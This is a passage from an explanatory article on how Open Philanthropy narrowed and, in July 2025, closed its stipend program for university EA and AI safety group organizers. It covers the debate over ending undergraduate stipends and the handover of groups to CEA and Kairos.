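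The published pay scales covered only the US and the UK, which accounted for just under half of the places on the list. Open Philanthropy set stipends everywhere else according to the local cost of living and other local factors, so students there could not have worked out from the program page what the fellowship would pay.

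## How the terms were narrowed and the program closed, 2024 to 2026

By December 2024, Open Philanthropy had lowered the top of its part-time pay range. On 10 December, Rose announced two further restrictions for anyone who applied after the end of the year. EA groups could no longer apply for stipends or expenses, and would have to seek funding from CEA, which had funded them before 2022. Undergraduates could no longer get stipends, whatever their group's subject. Groups outside EA could still apply for expenses, and non-students who organized for them full-time could still be paid.

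In the original announcement, Rose treated all students alike, so graduate students lost their stipends too. On 21 January 2025, Rose called this an oversight and restored stipends for graduate students at non-EA groups. Paying graduate students was less unconventional than paying undergraduates, and Rose thought that graduate students, on average, gave up more valuable work to organize.

Open Philanthropy closed the whole program on 22 July 2025, with immediate effect, and passed most AI safety groups to Kairos.

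| When a group applied | EA groups | AI safety groups | Groups on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 31 December 2024 | Stipends and expenses from Open Philanthropy | Stipends and expenses from Open Philanthropy | Stipends and expenses from Open Philanthropy |
| 1 to 20 January 2025 | Expenses from CEA | Expenses from Open Philanthropy, and stipends for full-time non-students | Same as AI safety groups |
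| 21 January to 21 July 2025 | Expenses from CEA | As above, plus stipends for graduate students | Same as AI safety groups |
| From 22 July 2025 | Expenses from CEA | Expenses from Kairos, and stipends for some graduate students | No successor named |

Open Philanthropy gave much the same reason for both handovers. Rose wrote that funding university groups well takes an unusual amount of energy, and that the responsible team now made grants in more areas than in 2022. CEA's staff already mentored organizers and ran retreats for them, so they knew more about the groups than a funder that only read applications. Rose thought Open Philanthropy had been "an okay home" for the program but was not set up to be an excellent one. The move also suited Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, which wanted to focus on fewer strategies. Rose said this aim was indirectly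 connected to the move and that Good Ventures was not leaving the area.

Open Philanthropy said in its closing notice that it had not previously seen a clear candidate to take over the AI safety groups, but now thought Kairos had a strong team and a substantial record of supporting organizers. It also thought organizers had benefited from more active support than it could give. In 2022, Zabel had named too little support as a risk. Open Philanthropy said both when it narrowed the terms and when it closed the program that it thought as highly of student groups as before.

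### Why undergraduates lost their stipends

Rose called the decision on stipends "tough and non-obvious", and the evidence was mixed. Open Philanthropy had surveyed organizers it funded. On average, they reported that stipends had made them more motivated and effective and had led them to spend more hours on their groups. Some could not have organized at all without the money. Rose described the overall effect as substantive but not enormous.

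The same organizers said other students often took a mildly to moderately negative view of the stipends. Some organizers were reluctant to mention them because they worried about how people would react. Open Philanthropy also noted that university groups in other fields seldom paid undergraduates for part-time organizing.

Open Philanthropy published no figures from these surveys, such as how many organizers answered, how many extra hours they worked or how many would have quit. Both findings also have weaknesses that better figures would not fully remove. Organizers who received stipends had an obvious interest in reporting that stipends worked, and few people can say reliably how hard they would have worked unpaid. The evidence about campus opinion came from organizers, not from other students, so the sample would not have included anyone who had quietly avoided a group because its leaders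 were paid.

Rose settled the question partly with the idea of "spending weirdness points wisely". On this view, people tolerate only so much that seems odd, so a group that discusses unusual ideas about AI or charity should avoid also seeming odd for paying its organizers. Rose cited an earlier post by George Rosenfeld, later a colleague at Open Philanthropy, who had found that defending EA's spending took up much of his first conversations with newcomers. Rosenfeld wrote when EA organizations spent more freely, but Rose thought some of the same dynamics still applied.

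Open Philanthropy continued to pay for retreats, food and sometimes office space, although these are also unusual at some universities. Rose thought their benefits were greater relative to their costs.

### The argument over appearances

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, objected that Open Philanthropy was wasting money to look frugal, because giving up cost-effective grants meant it had to spend more elsewhere to do the same amount of good. He also thought that organizers would now have more to explain. Instead of defending their pay as a good use of money, they would have to say that it made sense by the group's own principles but that the funder had stopped paying them because people found it strange. Habryka expected this to lose more respect in the long run than the stipends had.

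Zach Stein-Perlman replied that the argument was circular. He said Open Philanthropy would have compromised its principles only if it believed that ending stipends did less good overall, counting the effects on reputation, and it evidently believed the opposite. If it had given too much weight to the impressions of students who knew little about EA, it had made an ordinary mistake.

Habryka answered that this defense could justify almost anything, including misdescribing EA's principles to people because it might lead them to act better. The students who were put off by stipends were also the ones the group hoped to teach about cost-effectiveness, so telling them that the funder had expected them not to understand would be a bad way to start.

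Another commenter, David T, questioned whether the stipends had been cost-effective. He suggested that paid organizers may do more than volunteers, but not enough more to justify the cost. He also suggested that a group may be worse at its main job, attracting people to altruism, if its leaders are paid unusually well for work that volunteers do in nearly every other student society. Habryka conceded that he was inferring Open Philanthropy's view from past conversations with its staff, who had rated university group funding well above most other grants.

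David T's point is easier to see with numbers. Suppose an undergraduate would organize for 6 hours a week without pay and 10 hours with a stipend of $24 an hour, the middle of the revised US range:

10 hours × $24 = $240 a week

$240 ÷ 4 extra hours = $60 for each extra hour

If the student would not have organized at all without the stipend, each extra hour costs only $24. The average cost depends on how many organizers were in each position. Open Philanthropy asked about this but did not publish the answers. The staff opinions that Habryka recalled don't help either, because they were about university groups as a whole. A funder could think groups were among its best grants and still think most of the benefit came from the books, food and retreats.

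Stein-Perlman and David T had the stronger case on principle. Reputation is part of what a funder gets when it pays for outreach, so the funder should take it into account. Habryka's prediction about long-run respect is harder to dismiss, but nobody in the discussion had evidence for or against it.

### Students who could not afford to work unpaid

Some organizers worried more about who would be left to run the groups. Weronika, the only organizer of a new EA group, wrote in a comment on the Centre for Effective Altruism's response to the changes that a part-time grant from Open Philanthropy had been "a game changer". Weronika was not in financial difficulty, but without the grant would have needed a job at some point to cover living costs, and could not have combined a job with a degree and running the group. Weronika feared that without stipends, existing groups would lose capacity, some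 would close, and only well-off students would be able to organize.

One commenter suggested that few organizers had applied mainly because they needed the money. Another thought that "difficult financial situation" was the wrong test, since ordinary students work. This commenter cited a survey of 10,000 UK students in which 56% of full-time undergraduates had paid jobs, working an average of 14.5 hours a week, and a US figure of 43% for full-time students. Three quarters of the UK students with jobs worked to meet their living costs.

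That average is almost the same as the 15 hours a week or less that Open Philanthropy most often paid for at the start of the program, so for many students a stipend would have replaced a job with about the same hours. But students also serve unpaid on ordinary committees, for perhaps 2 to 5 hours a week by the same commenter's estimate. Ending stipends probably harmed groups with only one organizer, like Weronika's, more than groups that could divide the work among several people.

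Jason, a frequent commenter on the EA Forum, proposed keeping stipends for organizers in financial need and capping them at the usual student wage at each university. In the US, a funder could look at whether applicants received need-based financial aid, how much the federal aid system expected their families to contribute, or whether they were giving up a part-time campus job. Jason was concerned about fairness in hiring as well as in the groups themselves. EA jobs are very competitive and organizing experience helps people get them, so unpaid organizing gives an advantage to students whose families can support them.

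This proposal would have cost less and addressed much of Rose's concern about appearances, since a modest stipend for a student who needs it looks like pay from an ordinary campus job. But students would have had to disclose their finances to a funder that might later consider them for other grants, and one commenter warned that applicants often have reasons not to mention money problems. Tests based on US financial aid would not have worked in most of the other countries where Open Philanthropy funded groups. Open Philanthropy did not adopt the idea.

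### EA groups after the move to CEA

CEA had never stopped paying for EA groups' expenses, so the main uncertainty was about stipends. It had taken over funding for the two full-time EA university organizers in summer 2024. In December it wrote that paying part-time organizers could be valuable, especially alongside mentorship, but that it lacked the capacity to set this up and saw the drawbacks Rose had described. It hoped to publish more by the following summer. Joris Pijpers, who led its university groups team, agreed with Weronika that some organizers probably depended on stipends and said the important question was how many.

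The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had already suspended its own guaranteed stipends for organizers of new EA groups in late 2023, because it believed the money could do more good elsewhere. It did so when it merged its accelerator for new groups into its Organiser Support Programme, a three-week mentorship course that many organizers continued for a whole semester.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) does not seem to have announced a separate decision on part-time stipends since then. But in October 2026, its *Group Support Grants* still said the grants could not pay for anyone's time or living expenses. CEA referred organizers who wanted pay to a list of other funders.

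Groups had to fit their expenses within itemized limits, based on prices in San Francisco and adjusted for the local cost of living:

- Snacks and drinks could cost up to $6 a person at each event.
- Meals could cost up to $20 a person, normally once or twice a semester.
- Venues could cost about $200 an event.
- A two-night retreat could cost up to $150 a person, with at most one retreat a semester.

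CEA's default totals were $400 to $1,500 a year for smaller groups, $1,500 to $4,500 for medium ones and $4,500 to $9,000 for larger ones. The $7,500 budget that Open Philanthropy had given as typical would have fallen in the top band. That budget included $3,000 for a retreat, which would have been within the limit for 20 people, and $2,800 for food, which would have bought snacks for about 15 people at 30 weekly meetings. An established group with typical spending could therefore have kept most of its program, but a small group would have had much less money, and CEA was less likely to approve a retreat for a first-time applicant.

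The process also involved more paperwork. At least one organizer needed CEA's approval, which usually meant an interview of 20 to 25 minutes about EA and how to run a group. About three quarters of active lead organizers passed, and those who failed had to wait six months to try again. A grant could take up to seven weeks. Organizers had to report on their spending halfway through and at the end, and ask before moving money between purposes.

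Grant payments stopped for part of the first year while CEA was separating from its parent charity, Effective Ventures. CEA Groups Team and Jemima (2025) warned in *Important announcement for groups* that CEA could not pay out any grants in June or July 2025. They expected this to affect mainly groups whose semesters began around then, such as some in Australia, Singapore, Brazil and India. Payments resumed on 11 August.

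The number of highly engaged members rose at EA groups supported by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) as Open Philanthropy's stipends were ending. CEA counted about 275 in 2025 at the groups in its main support program, up from about 200 in 2024. At the pilot universities, where it offered more help, the number rose from 36 to 84. But the last stipends ran until about the middle of 2025, and CEA was expanding its own support at the same time, so these figures are weak evidence of how losing the stipends affected the groups.

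### AI safety groups after the move to Kairos

Kairos had been running the Fieldbuilder Support Program, a mentorship scheme for AI safety organizers. Covarrubias and Topaz (2025), in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, announced that Pathfinder would replace both that scheme and Open Philanthropy's fellowship, combining money with advice. They published the announcement on the day Open Philanthropy's fellowship closed. Applications for the first round were due on 6 August, which gave organizers 15 days to apply.

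Under the launch terms, each group received $500 to get started. Its organizers then drafted a budget with their mentors' help, and Kairos provided longer-term funding based on it. Kairos said that groups would receive about as much as they had from Open Philanthropy and that its bar for accepting organizers would be similar, though with slightly different criteria. The mentors were organizers, typically with at least a year's experience. In the first round, they held three weekly one-hour calls, then continued monthly or every two months.

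Most groups no longer received the money themselves. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit, acted as fiscal sponsor and handled the funds of groups that had no legal entity. Organizers of these groups paid expenses with a card that had a spending cap, while groups with a legal entity received ordinary grants.

Pathfinder offered undergraduates no stipend. Selected graduate students could get one, and at launch Kairos thought BERI might hire them as contractors or employees. Open Philanthropy's fellows had been neither. Hiring the graduate students would have made their tax position clearer, but it would have been harder for an international student to argue that organizing was not employment.

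Experienced organizers who did not need a mentor could apply for a separate Pathfinder Support Grant at any time of year. According to Kairos' *Pathfinder Support Grants*, the grant was at first mainly for people who had been through Pathfinder or its predecessor, so an organizer with two years of Open Philanthropy grants might still have had to join the mentorship program. Kairos later relaxed this and also welcomed people from similar fellowships, according to its spring 2026 form, *Apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant*, which asked applicants whether they had taken part in Open Philanthropy's. Kairos had originally promised a decision within a month, but organizers who applied by the 23 November deadline might now wait until 2 February, about ten weeks.

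Kairos also asked on this form how many graduate students would spend at least 15 hours a week on organizing. If that was the threshold for a stipend, it was stricter than Open Philanthropy's rules, which allowed a group leader to request money even for organizers working less than 10 hours a week.

In fall 2025, Kairos had 65 Pathfinder fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries. At least 37 of those universities must have had only one fellow, although Kairos encouraged all of a group's main organizers to apply. By mid-2026, Kairos was supporting more than 100 organizers a semester, up from 15 when it began.

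The latest round closed on 28 July 2026. According to Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!*, the application took about an hour and included recorded answers to two short questions. Applicants were due to hear back by 3 August. *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students* (Ogar, 2026) listed much the same terms as the year before. Fellows could live anywhere in the world, but they had to lead or plan to found an AI safety group and know enough to explain the main risks to a beginner. Groups could apply for funding for a wide range of expenses, including computing power and pizza, and only graduate students could apply for a stipend.

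Open Philanthropy still paid for much of this work indirectly. Kairos announced in 2026 that Open Philanthropy had committed $50 million to it over two years. Kairos also runs a large research mentorship program and several workshop series, so this sum is not comparable to the fellowship's grants.

Some of the new money was for paying organizers, though not undergraduate ones. Kairos planned to fund regional organizers who would each serve several groups. It also funded the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, whose founders wanted to start groups at universities without one. By their count, only 37 of the top 100 US universities had an AI safety group. They thought one of the main obstacles was that running a new group takes time, and the students best suited to it are often busy. In 2022, Open Philanthropy had tried to solve this problem by paying those students. The initiative's leaders instead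 proposed to do some of the organizing themselves or bring in volunteers from other groups.

### Groups on forecasting, biosecurity and rationality

Saul Munn asked in December 2024 what the changes meant for university groups focused on neither EA nor AI safety, such as forecasting, biosecurity and rationality clubs. Pijpers suggested reading "AI safety groups" in the announcements as "non-EA groups". On that reading, which fits Rose's wording, these clubs lost undergraduate stipends but could still apply to Open Philanthropy for expenses. Munn asked Open Philanthropy to confirm this but got no public reply on Rose's post.

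They lost that option too in July 2025. On its program page, Open Philanthropy directed EA groups to CEA and AI safety groups to Kairos, and named no funder for other groups. Organizations with full-time staff that ran programs for university students could apply through its general application form, but few student clubs have any staff.

Neither successor was a natural alternative. CEA's grants were unsuitable for groups devoted to a single cause, but an EA group could use one for a project on such a cause. Students might therefore have been able to run a biosecurity reading group within an EA society. Kairos accepted a fairly wide range of AI groups. *Start an AI safety group with the Pathfinder Fellowship* included groups on AI policy, AI security and AI welfare, but a forecasting club would have had to become an AI group to qualify. Kairos later took over workshops for people interested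 in biosecurity, which could help individual students but did not fund their clubs.
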